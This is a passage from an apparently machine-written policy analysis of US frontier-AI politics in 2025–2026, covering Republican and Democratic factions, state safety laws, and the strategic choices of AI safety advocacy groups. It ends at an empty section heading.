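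Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has gone further in public. With Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, he introduced a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. In November he and two Democrats became co-chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety.

### How the White House changed course

In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order. His own order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), described Biden's as an attempt to "paralyze this industry". It created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Trump also told Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to draft a federal law that would override state rules, except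 those on child safety and on how a state buys and uses AI.

An executive order can put pressure on a state, though it cannot repeal the state's laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that critics thought the new law dropped important safety and testing duties.

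On 20 March 2026, the White House published recommendations to Congress that included rules to protect children and a ban on state regulation of AI development. CSET observed that frontier AI risks were not a major focus. The White House recommended that national security agencies understand what frontier models could do and plan for problems, but it proposed no duties for developers.

Sacks's term as czar ended days later. DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) states that his 130-day appointment had expired, while a journalist quoted in The Week's *AI* wrote that the White House had pushed him out. Either way, he kept his direct access to Trump, which mattered more than his title during the next fight.

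That fight was over Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed national security officials in the spring. A White House team spent months preparing an order that would have the government review new models before release, in a process Basu describes as a 90-day review. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but Sacks talked him out of it in a last-minute call, according to the Wall Street Journal report, which relies on unnamed sources for its account of these disputes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared AI-led attacks on banks, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed Trump to sign a smaller version.

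He did so on 2 June. The final text (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to test models' hacking abilities in secret and decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers may then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The order expressly rules out using this program to create mandatory licensing.

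Ten days later, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models on national security grounds. Because Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, it blocked everyone, according to Freedom Bunker. The administration had rejected a general licensing system but was still willing to use existing powers against one company at short notice.

Demis Hassabis, a senior AI scientist at Google's parent company, made the next proposal, a standards body that AI companies would fund, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk told Trump that the body could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not approve the proposal.

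In September Amodei and other company leaders called for the industry to slow down together. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" when AI companies begged for regulation. Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and audits for frontier models. The accord is voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Blumenthal called it unenforceable because companies could stop feeling "morally bound".

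The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who has attacked effective altruism by name, is also a member. Bessent's membership gives the advocates of more scrutiny a representative, but Trump said the Force's job is to keep America in the lead.

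The administration kept sending mixed signals after the midterms. In November the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centers abroad. Meanwhile, Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Huang, who had resigned during the scandal.

### Which Republicans to cultivate

Twice in 2026, a few executives and advisers stopped a plan for more oversight by speaking to Trump directly. A group that had spent those months advising White House staff could have made a good case to the right officials and still lost. Working with legislators is usually safer, because their bills and votes are public and one phone call cannot cancel a bill. But a group cannot ignore the White House while Trump holds the veto. Approaching Bessent's staff is worthwhile for a group with evidence about attacks on banks, as long as the group does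 not assume that Trump shares their interest.

Job titles are a weak guide to influence. Sacks changed an executive order two months after leaving his post. In January, Cruz, Mast and Hawley will lose their chairs and Thune will stop being majority leader. They will no longer decide which bills get a hearing or a vote, but Democrats will have more reason to court the senators among them. The Senate will also lose Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring. He rejected Trump's "hoax" claim and was open to turning industry rules into law.

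It makes sense to choose the measure first and then look for Republicans with a record on it.

| Measure | Republicans who have backed it | Main Republican obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export limits | Mast, Johnson | Trump approved H200 sales to China |
| Federal testing of frontier models | Hawley, Obernolte | Sacks opposed a long review before release |
| Liability for developers | Hawley, Blackburn | Sacks considers existing law largely sufficient |
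| Power to block or shut down models | Moran; Thune and Cruz in private talks | Trump's June order ruled out licensing |
| A national standard that overrides state laws | Trump, Obernolte, Cruz | Fiefia and other defenders of state laws |

A group can work with Mast on chips and with Hawley on liability without asking either to accept the other's bill. It cannot easily work with both sides on preemption. If it told Obernolte that it wants one national rule and told Fiefia that it will defend state laws, both men would soon stop trusting it.

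Hawley, Vance and the investors around Sacks have little else in common, but they all distrust large AI companies that ask for regulation. Hawley answered "no, no, no" to proposals that would exempt the companies from antitrust law or let them help write the rules. A safety group that takes money from Anthropic, or campaigns with it, should expect the same distrust from all of them. It could answer that distrust better if it backed at least one measure that the leading developers oppose, such as liability.

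Basu reports that people inside AI companies also fear that warnings about catastrophe will come to sound like opposition to Trump. Republicans such as Moran and Hawley make that less likely, but only if groups let them lead on a bill instead of adding their names at the end. The FRONTIER Act will test this early in 2027. Trahan's new version should please many of the safety advocates who disliked the old one, and House Democrats have enough votes to pass it without Obernolte. Senate Democrats would need four Republican votes, so a group that backs the new version needs to find out where those would come from before it gives up on Obernolte.

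## Where Democrats and progressives disagree on frontier AI

House Democrats could pass Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act next year without Republican help even if they lost about 40 of their own members' votes. It is hard to predict how many they would lose. Democrats have argued over frontier AI since at least 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a safety bill that his own party had passed. Legislators who wrote frontier safety laws, centrists close to the technology industry, progressives who distrust corporate power, and unions and civil rights groups all want different things from an AI law.

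### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have created a state board to oversee frontier models. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi considered most of the bill's safeguards modest, since a company would mainly have had to write a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

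Elon Musk and several leading researchers supported the bill, while Google and OpenAI opposed it, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also asked Newsom to sign it. Some of the best-known opponents were California Democrats, including former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, Representative Ro Khanna and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, who feared for the city's economy. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, lobbied state legislators against it.

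Lofgren argued that the federal government should write the rules on AI risk and base them on empirical data, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She, Khanna and six other House Democrats also worried about open-source software, which anyone can download and change. They told Newsom in a letter, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), that it was unreasonable to expect developers to control everything users did with their products. The bill's shutdown rule partly addressed this objection by applying only to models a developer still controlled, but the legal risk might still have deterred companies from releasing models openly.

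Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" lead in AI instead of large companies. Newsom's explanation fits poorly with hers. He thought the bill's strict requirements could burden California's leading AI companies, but he also complained that it ignored small companies. He wrote in his veto message, quoted by Michigan Public (2024), that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

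Senator Wiener pointed out that the message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In a statement from his office, he made what is still the best argument for state frontier laws: the companies admitted the risks were real, nobody could enforce their voluntary promises, and Congress was not going to act.

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It has no shutdown rule, no outside audits and no special liability for catastrophic harm, and its main requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These changes answered several objections from 2024. Startups and universities are far below the revenue threshold, and incident reports should provide some of the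 evidence Lofgren wanted. But companies still write their own plans, and the state cannot stop them from releasing a model.

Assemblyman Alex Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* The version the legislature passed would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, negotiated that ban out of the law and lowered the fines before signing it in December 2025. In both states, a Democratic governor accepted disclosure requirements but resisted stronger controls.

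Disclosure has since become the common ground in Congress too. Trahan's office said the FRONTIER Act would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the House kill switch bill, wants to go further and bring back the kind of shutdown rule that Newsom vetoed. Until recently, Lieu warned that regulation might hold back innovation.

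### Centrists close to the industry

Leading the Future has endorsed Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, and its Democratic arm supported Ritchie Torres of New York in his primary. Democrats on their side of the party argue that AI could bring better health care, higher productivity and new jobs, and that Democrats who try to stop it will give up those benefits. Third Way, a centrist think tank, calls its version of this position "tech realism". It favors safety guardrails, consumer protection and help for workers, and rejects both an unregulated industry and an indefinite pause.

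Even this is too defensive for the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), which calls on pragmatic members of both parties to speed up the use of AI in hospitals, schools and transport. It also supports making data centers pay their fair share of electricity costs and spending more federal money on AI safety research. It lists Governors Maura Healey of Massachusetts and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan among the Democrats who have resisted blanket opposition to data centers because the centers bring investment.

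Industry support is a poor guide to how these members will vote. Public First Action, the rival network, has also run television ads praising Gottheimer, as part of a campaign against a federal law that could stop states from dealing with AI scams. Sam Liccardo, who represents much of Silicon Valley and has Leading the Future's endorsement, told Saxena that his priority was catastrophic risk, including AI systems that pursue goals their operators did not intend. He thinks Congress could move quickly on disclosure and outside audits because large developers and safety advocates both support them. Safety groups would overlook a possible ally in Liccardo if they treated everyone Leading the Future endorses as an opponent.

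### Progressives, unions and civil rights groups

Progressives start from who owns AI and who pays for it. Their priorities are clearest in the data center moratorium bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez brought to the House in June. It would stop the construction and expansion of AI data centers, defined to include those above 20 megawatts, until Congress passed new laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that these laws would have to protect workers from displacement, keep electricity bills from rising and give communities a say over construction.

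The list also includes government review of AI products before deployment, which is close to what many safety groups want. But progressives would block construction until the industry accepted regulation, while SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act regulate developers without restricting construction. Blocking construction would give Congress far more leverage, but it would also stop projects unrelated to dangerous models. Only nine House Democrats had co-sponsored the progressives' bill by late June.

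Sanders has also proposed a sovereign wealth fund that would give the public stakes in major AI companies and, by his estimate, pay every American $1,000. The proposal deals with who should gain if the technology works, which safety bills leave open, and has little to do with whether a model is safe.

Unions make a related argument that workers need protection as well as safety rules, because a model could pass every test for weapons and loss of control and still put an accountant out of work. The moratorium bill would require prevailing wages, apprenticeships and agreements with construction unions on future data centers. Those terms may matter to unions whose members would otherwise lose building work.

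Civil rights groups argue that AI is already harming people. Software helps decide who gets a job interview, how much people pay for insurance and whom the police visit, and a law limited to catastrophes would do nothing for people whom the software treats unfairly. Surveillance has made the issue more urgent for many Democrats. In November, Representative Delia Ramirez of Illinois and 26 colleagues questioned 12 technology contractors about their work for the Department of Homeland Security, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

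### Why some progressives distrust extinction warnings

Some of this distrust comes from an older quarrel between two groups of researchers. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the poor treatment of workers who label data, while AI safety researchers mostly study whether humans can keep control of more capable systems. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the biases and environmental costs of large language models. When the Future of Life Institute cited it in the 2023 letter calling for a pause, the four researchers objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers and concentrating power.

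Their objection assumes that attention to one danger takes it away from another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not settle what happens in a legislature, where time is scarce and a sponsor may drop an anti-discrimination clause to save the rest of a bill.

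A second complaint is that the warnings help the companies, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful to investors. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that colleagues thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, The New Republic wondered whether this was a cry for help, personal branding or marketing. thezvi answers that AI companies discourage employees from discussing the subject, so the most worried ones often have to resign first. This is a reasonable defense of the people who resign, but a weaker one of the companies, which could discourage unplanned warnings and still benefit from official ones.

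The third doubt is about funding, because Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, most of what the group has raised. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* points out that Anthropic, like OpenAI, needs many more data centers, and that the network has helped an established Democrat defeat a progressive challenger. It also accuses Anthropic of supporting a California safety law only after helping to weaken it. A progressive can therefore see the contest between the two AI election networks as one between rival companies.

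Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, would prefer that none of these political committees existed. But since they do, he told The New Republic, he was glad that some of the money supported regulation. Other safety advocates can answer the charge of company influence by saying they take no company money, if that is true. A group that does take it will find the charge harder to rebut, even if the donor never asks for anything.

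### How the incidents of 2026 moved the party

In the progressive news site Common Dreams, campaign veterans from a group called Guardrails urged Democrats to stop quietly accepting the AI industry's money and make AI regulation their own issue. That approach is risky for a bipartisan safety group, because Republicans would have less reason to support a cause that Democrats had claimed.

Coxon's resignation had a larger effect. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That month he arranged to meet one representative, and about six came to ask questions, according to an article that thezvi quotes. Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members* reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, rejected Trump's description of AI fears as a hoax and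 called for immediate action.

The House was still under Republican control, and the only AI-related bill it scheduled for a vote the following week, which passed 417–3, was about electricity costs. According to Financial Express' *Trump’s ‘next oil’ boom targeted in new US bill* (2026), it would make state regulators consider charging large data centers the full cost of supplying them. The two parties could agree on who should pay for power much sooner than on how to handle a dangerous model.

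The most important convert was Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to thezvi, the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had persuaded him before September that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Casar kept his economic arguments. On 6 September, Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026) reported his call to resist "AI oligarchs" and job losses. Eight days later, in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he compared superintelligent AI to a superweapon.

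On 23 September, Casar and Sanders released a bill to ban superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could disempower humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban would include systems with early signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Depending on how regulators interpret those criteria, the ban might cover some existing models.

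Casar answers the China argument by saying that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow both countries while they negotiated a treaty. He does not address the likelihood that Chinese developers would copy less and build more themselves if the pause lasted. Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, also called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, but did not go as far as Casar.

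The bill put some safety groups in the unfamiliar position of asking for less than progressives. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but preferred a more measured approach. There is also disagreement over who should inspect developers. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, Casar told a Washington audience that a public agency should do it and that company-funded auditors were not enough. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on independent organizations to verify what developers do.

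On October 29, Casar and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, joined 11 colleagues in introducing a resolution against any federal rescue of failing AI companies. The sponsors would rule out emergency loans, new capital and large payments to departing executives, and would help workers and retirees instead. The resolution would not be binding, but Casar wants an early vote in the new Congress so that every member has to take a position, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*.

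The idea of refusing AI companies a bailout spread beyond the Progressive Caucus after the election. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reported that the California senator planned to introduce his own version. The promise does not address model safety, but it lets Democrats oppose AI companies without taking a position on extinction risk. Some progressives already want to widen it. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that a permitting bill the Senate passed in November would prop up the industry by loosening rules.

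### The House commission and the committees

Jeffries set up the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy in December 2025 to prepare a plan that Congress could act on. Its members are Lieu, Gottheimer, Lofgren, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Frank Pallone of New Jersey. Jeff Hauser, who runs the watchdog Revolving Door Project, called them favorites of the "tech oligarchs". In a review of campaign records published by Truthout, the news outlet The Lever found that the members had received unusually large support from AI-linked donors and political committees.

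The records show who received money but not what the donors got for it. Several members have taken positions the industry is unlikely to have wanted. Lieu wants mandatory kill switches, Pallone has called for a national data center moratorium, and Foushee joined Casar on a bill to prevent mass unemployment from AI. Lofgren's 2024 objections to SB 1047 matter more now because she is set to lead the House Science Committee and has named AI as one of her priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Pallone is the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the FRONTIER Act before it.

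Two days after the midterms, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, to choose committee leaders who would support binding safeguards, protect stronger state laws and refuse money from the industry's super PACs. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that Demand Progress, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Tech Oversight Project led the effort, and that civil rights groups joined it. The groups agreed on these terms despite the old divide between ethics and safety.

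Democrats have not agreed on which committee should write the rules. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party, wants a joint committee of both chambers to deal with AI systems that do AI research (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, 2026). In October Jeffries would not rule out a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against losing part of their jurisdiction, according to Lau and colleagues. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer, who has not taken a position, over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee.

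Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act may be the first real test of party unity. It would preserve stronger state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones. The 50 groups asked for the first change, and the others suit the legislators who wrote state safety laws. But centrists who supported the original bill because it promised one national standard would get much less of what they wanted.

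### What each camp asks of a policy group

Few of these politicians have published terms for working with outside groups, but their bills and quarrels make most of the terms fairly clear.

Wiener and Bores want groups to defend state laws against preemption and to support legislators when the industry attacks them. Bores lost a congressional primary in June after AI interests spent heavily on both sides. Both legislators also need evidence that disclosure works, which a group could provide by checking whether companies follow the safety plans that SB 53 requires them to publish.

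Centrist Democrats want to know what a rule will cost and whether it will spare small companies. A group approaching Gottheimer or Liccardo should bring a clear threshold and an estimate of how many developers the rule would cover. It should also be ready to say what it likes about AI, because centrists are trying not to look opposed to the technology.

The progressives around Casar want binding rules enforced by a public agency, and they want their allies to keep their distance from AI companies. The second condition could become awkward for ARI, which helped lead the letter against industry super PAC money, because its president, Brad Carson, also leads Public First Action, which Anthropic funds. Anthropic gave part of that money on the condition that the group not spend it on elections, according to an Intercept report described by HR NEWS (2026). Progressives may still see little difference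 between one company's political money and another's. ARI would do better to explain the arrangement to Casar's staff before an opponent does.

Unions and civil rights groups need a different promise from a safety group, which is that it will not trade away worker or anti-discrimination protections as soon as a Republican objects. A group that cannot promise this should say so before it asks for their support. It could then back those protections in a separate bill, but unless it also lobbied for that bill, its partners would have good reason to think it had used them.

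## Choosing between neutral expertise and open advocacy

Wiener, Gottheimer and Casar all want outside groups to take a side on particular bills. Some groups offer neutral expertise instead. They test models, answer officials' questions and publish the options with the drawbacks of each, but they leave the choice to elected officials. Groups that practice open advocacy tell officials which option to choose, endorse or draft bills, and press legislators for their votes.

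A group can be nonpartisan whether it offers neutral expertise or openly advocates for policies. The Center for AI Policy, which asked Congress for binding rules on frontier AI, called itself "completely independent and nonpartisan". It could press for a bill and still fit that description, but strictly speaking it could not endorse candidates, and it endorsed two for Congress, including the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr.

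### Where the groups stand

Most groups do some of both. The table runs from the most neutral to the most openly activist.

| Group | What it gives officials | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, the Georgetown research center | Analysis of proposals, such as the White House's plan for a federal AI law | Little beyond the recommendations in its reports |
| METR | Test results and testimony | More public information about models, safeguards and incidents |
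| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Policy research on a wide range of AI issues | Support for particular bills, and committee leaders who favor binding rules |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Advice on chip security | Support for particular bills, including SB 1047, which it co-sponsored |
| Center for AI Policy, until 2025 | Briefings and a complete draft law | Mandatory audits, and a federal office that could block a release |
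| PauseAI US | Volunteers who contact their own representatives | A treaty banning the most advanced AI until people know how to keep it safe |

A group's requests to staffers are a better guide to its posture than its legal form or its events. The Alliance for Secure AI is a charity, but it is suing several AI companies to freeze new models. The Center for AI Policy hosted panels on topics like AI and music, with speakers who held a range of views. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, said in a public appeal for donations in May 2025 that the panels' main purpose was to meet staffers who would otherwise not know the group existed.

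### Five decisions in order

A new group first has to decide what to offer officials. Congressional staff have little time for AI, and most research is several steps away from a bill a legislator could introduce. A neutral group can give staff from either party reliable answers to technical questions, while an advocacy group can offer a finished draft and some idea of who will support it. According to Green-Lowe, one of the most common questions in his group's meetings was what some other organization thought of the policy. Offices mostly want to back bills that can pass, so they need this political information as well as technical advice.

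Choosing between neutral expertise and open advocacy affects who will fund a group. Many foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money for charity) cannot or will not give to a 501(c)(4). Advocacy also worries cautious donors because a failed campaign can turn one party against the idea or leave a bad law in place, while a failed research grant usually just wastes the money. An advocacy group therefore has fewer potential donors, and fewer still if it refuses money from AI companies, as the Center for AI Policy did.

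The center was organized as a 501(c)(4), with a minimum budget of about $1.6 million a year. If it had been a charity using the numerical test, it could have spent $230,000 of that on lobbying, including $57,500 on appeals to the general public. That might have covered its two lobbyists, but not a campaign built around its own bill. The center tried to start a partner charity to attract donors who wanted a tax deduction. A private donor had pledged money for the charity, but IRS delays were still holding up the gift when the center ran short of cash.

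The group then has to decide whether to endorse bills. Endorsements help sponsors, especially on subjects that few people follow. In 2024 the center was the only organization listed as supporting the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to verify their customers' identities. Green-Lowe thought Congress took other groups' silence as a sign that experts did not consider the risk important. That is plausible, although the bill failed despite his endorsement.

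Endorsements are also risky because sponsors can change a bill after a group has praised it. Nine organizations praised the FRONTIER Act before Trahan rewrote its limits on state laws without Obernolte's agreement, so they may now have to disappoint one of the two sponsors. Seeking sponsors from both parties lowers the risk of looking partisan, but those sponsors can still disagree later.

Last, the group needs a plan for when the party in power rejects its findings. The Center for AI Policy faced this in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's AI order. In March the center sent the White House budget office suggestions for carrying out Trump's own order on AI, including testing the AI systems that the government buys. The center kept its finding that frontier models needed mandatory tests, but in April it published a new version of its model bill that relied more on private auditors and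 less on a federal bureaucracy, which it hoped Republicans would prefer.

A neutral group has less room to adapt, because officials come to it for its findings. If it drops an unwelcome finding to keep its meetings with one party, the other party has no reason to believe its next finding. It can instead keep publishing and take its results to legislators who are still interested, as METR did when it testified before Hawley the same month Trump called warnings about AI a hoax.

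### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy began work in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Its first money came from private donors and a fund called Lightspeed Grants, according to its launch announcement. It wanted Congress to pass laws strong enough to change how developers behave, and it was most worried about biological weapons, AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, and a gradual loss of human power.

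Its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, would have required private audits of the most advanced systems. A small federal office would have checked whether each audit was accurate and complete, and could have blocked a system's release if it was not satisfied. If a developer, the maker of an add-on and a user had together caused a catastrophe, victims could have recovered the full damages from any one of them. Private groups could have sued only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. The largest data centers would have had to verify their customers' identities, and wholesalers that sold 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter would have had to report those sales. The government could also have intervened at once if a system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

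The center did not ask for a pause in AI development. Green-Lowe wrote that when his staff raised the idea, congressional aides gave them "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, while proposing audits led to further meetings with more senior staff. He thought even binding rules were at the very edge of what Congress would discuss. Sixteen months later, Casar and Sanders released a bill for a pause, and Thune and Cruz were negotiating over a power to block unsafe models. No public evidence links either effort to the center's text. The incidents of 2026 had changed what legislators were willing to consider. Green-Lowe had expected Congress to act only after a mass movement or a frightening event, and he wanted to have a tested plan ready, but by that time his group had laid off most of its staff.

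In just under two years the center held 406 meetings with congressional offices and endorsed about a dozen bills. Three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It also said three senior members had accepted its edits to their bills, but it would not name them because that would have broken Washington's confidentiality norms. None of those three bills passed. Kean, whom the center had endorsed, later used some of its language in a letter to AI company leaders about their security promises. This is good evidence that the center had access, but weaker evidence that it had influence. A former employee later wrote that nobody really knew how much difference the group had made.

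The Center for AI Policy raised money easily in 2024, when several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. In 2025 funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, turned the center down, as did Longview Philanthropy and several smaller funds. In May the center had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly one month. It stopped most of its work in June, according to a notice from the center, which estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months. It continued two small activities, a network of young advocates and a confidential service for reviewing draft bills.

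Green-Lowe blamed funders' priorities for the shortage of political advocates in AI governance. In a series of essays, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), he estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate in the United States and argued that the ratio was backwards. Developers have strong financial reasons to release products early, and in his view only political pressure can change that. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail or promoted in Congress. He also counted the staff of five major funders and found the equivalent of 19 researchers but only 5 political advocates. He argued that the funders were backing the kind of work they knew, and none had published criteria that could have corrected the bias.

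He rounded somewhat generously in his count, treating people with two to four years of advocacy experience as half an advocate and people with about a year as 15 percent of one. The imbalance is still large, but it does not show that background caused the decisions, because a funder might prefer research for good reasons and hire researchers for the same reasons.

Most of the replies to him were about his own group. The former employee agreed that advocacy was short of money but conceded that the center had hired too quickly, put people in the wrong roles and lost two founding members early. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the center, but one of the fund's advisers declined to, explaining that more excellent policy groups had applied than the fund could support. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to ARI, which lobbies Congress, so it did not reject advocacy in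 principle.

Readers of the appeal suggested other causes. A government relations professional commented on Green-Lowe's post that press coverage linking AI safety groups to their funders had made it risky for prominent donors to support federal policy work. Another reader suspected that funders with stakes in AI companies were avoiding groups that might slow the industry down, but was not confident in the theory and mentioned an obvious exception, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who had funded the center.

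The case involves too many factors to prove that funders undervalue advocacy. The center had real management problems, and its most valuable work was secret, so donors had to take much of it on trust. But Green-Lowe is right that the funders' silence made matters worse. If they had told him in 2024 what results they expected, he could have changed course or hired fewer people.

### What experiments show about advocacy and trust

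Many experts avoid advocacy because they expect it to damage their credibility. Communication researcher John Kotcher told the earth science magazine Eos that scientists feel strong pressure from their profession to avoid anything that looks like advocacy. He and his colleagues tested whether the public shares that attitude.

*Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher et al., 2017) reports an experiment from the summer of 2014. According to a co-author's account in The Conversation, more than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The post had six versions, ranging from plain information to support for a specific policy. Five of the six left the credibility of both Wilson and his colleagues unharmed, according to the publisher's press release, which ScienceBlog reprinted. The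 exception was a call to build more nuclear power plants. An equally specific call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants did no such damage.

Each post had only about 200 readers, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of trust. The result is also an average for all adults, so trust could have risen in one party and fallen in the other without changing it. Simon Donner, a climate scientist, welcomed the study in a commentary but warned colleagues not to treat it as permission to say anything they liked.

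Beall, Myers and colleagues followed up in *Controversy matters* (2017) with four topics: flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. The scientist in the study either gave only information, proposed an uncontroversial solution or proposed a controversial one. Proposing a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. Readers' judgments depended partly on whether they thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. Both studies suggest that credibility depends more on which policy a scientist supports than on whether the scientist takes a position.

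Endorsing a candidate is riskier. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023) studied the effect in an experiment with about 4,000 people, half of whom read about the endorsement (Semafor, *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired*, 2023). According to UnHerd (2023), the experiment took place in July and August 2021, and the other half read about the journal's new website design.

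Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who read about the website. They also asked for fewer of its articles on Covid vaccines when offered them, and they trusted American scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly, but most of the increases were too small to rule out chance. The endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

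These results apply only partly to AI policy groups. The participants were members of the public reading a single message, while congressional staff meet advocates every day and can judge a group over many meetings. *Nature* also had a long-standing reputation to lose, which most AI groups lack. The difference between the studies' results can't be attributed entirely to supporting a candidate rather than a policy, because one study tested an unknown scientist in 2014 and the other tested a famous journal during a pandemic.

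The fall in trust in scientists generally should worry neutral groups most. It suggests that when one organization endorses a candidate, others in the field may lose trust too. Charities cannot make such endorsements, but a voter or staffer may not distinguish a charity from an election group that shares its president or its cause.

### Whether neutrality still works

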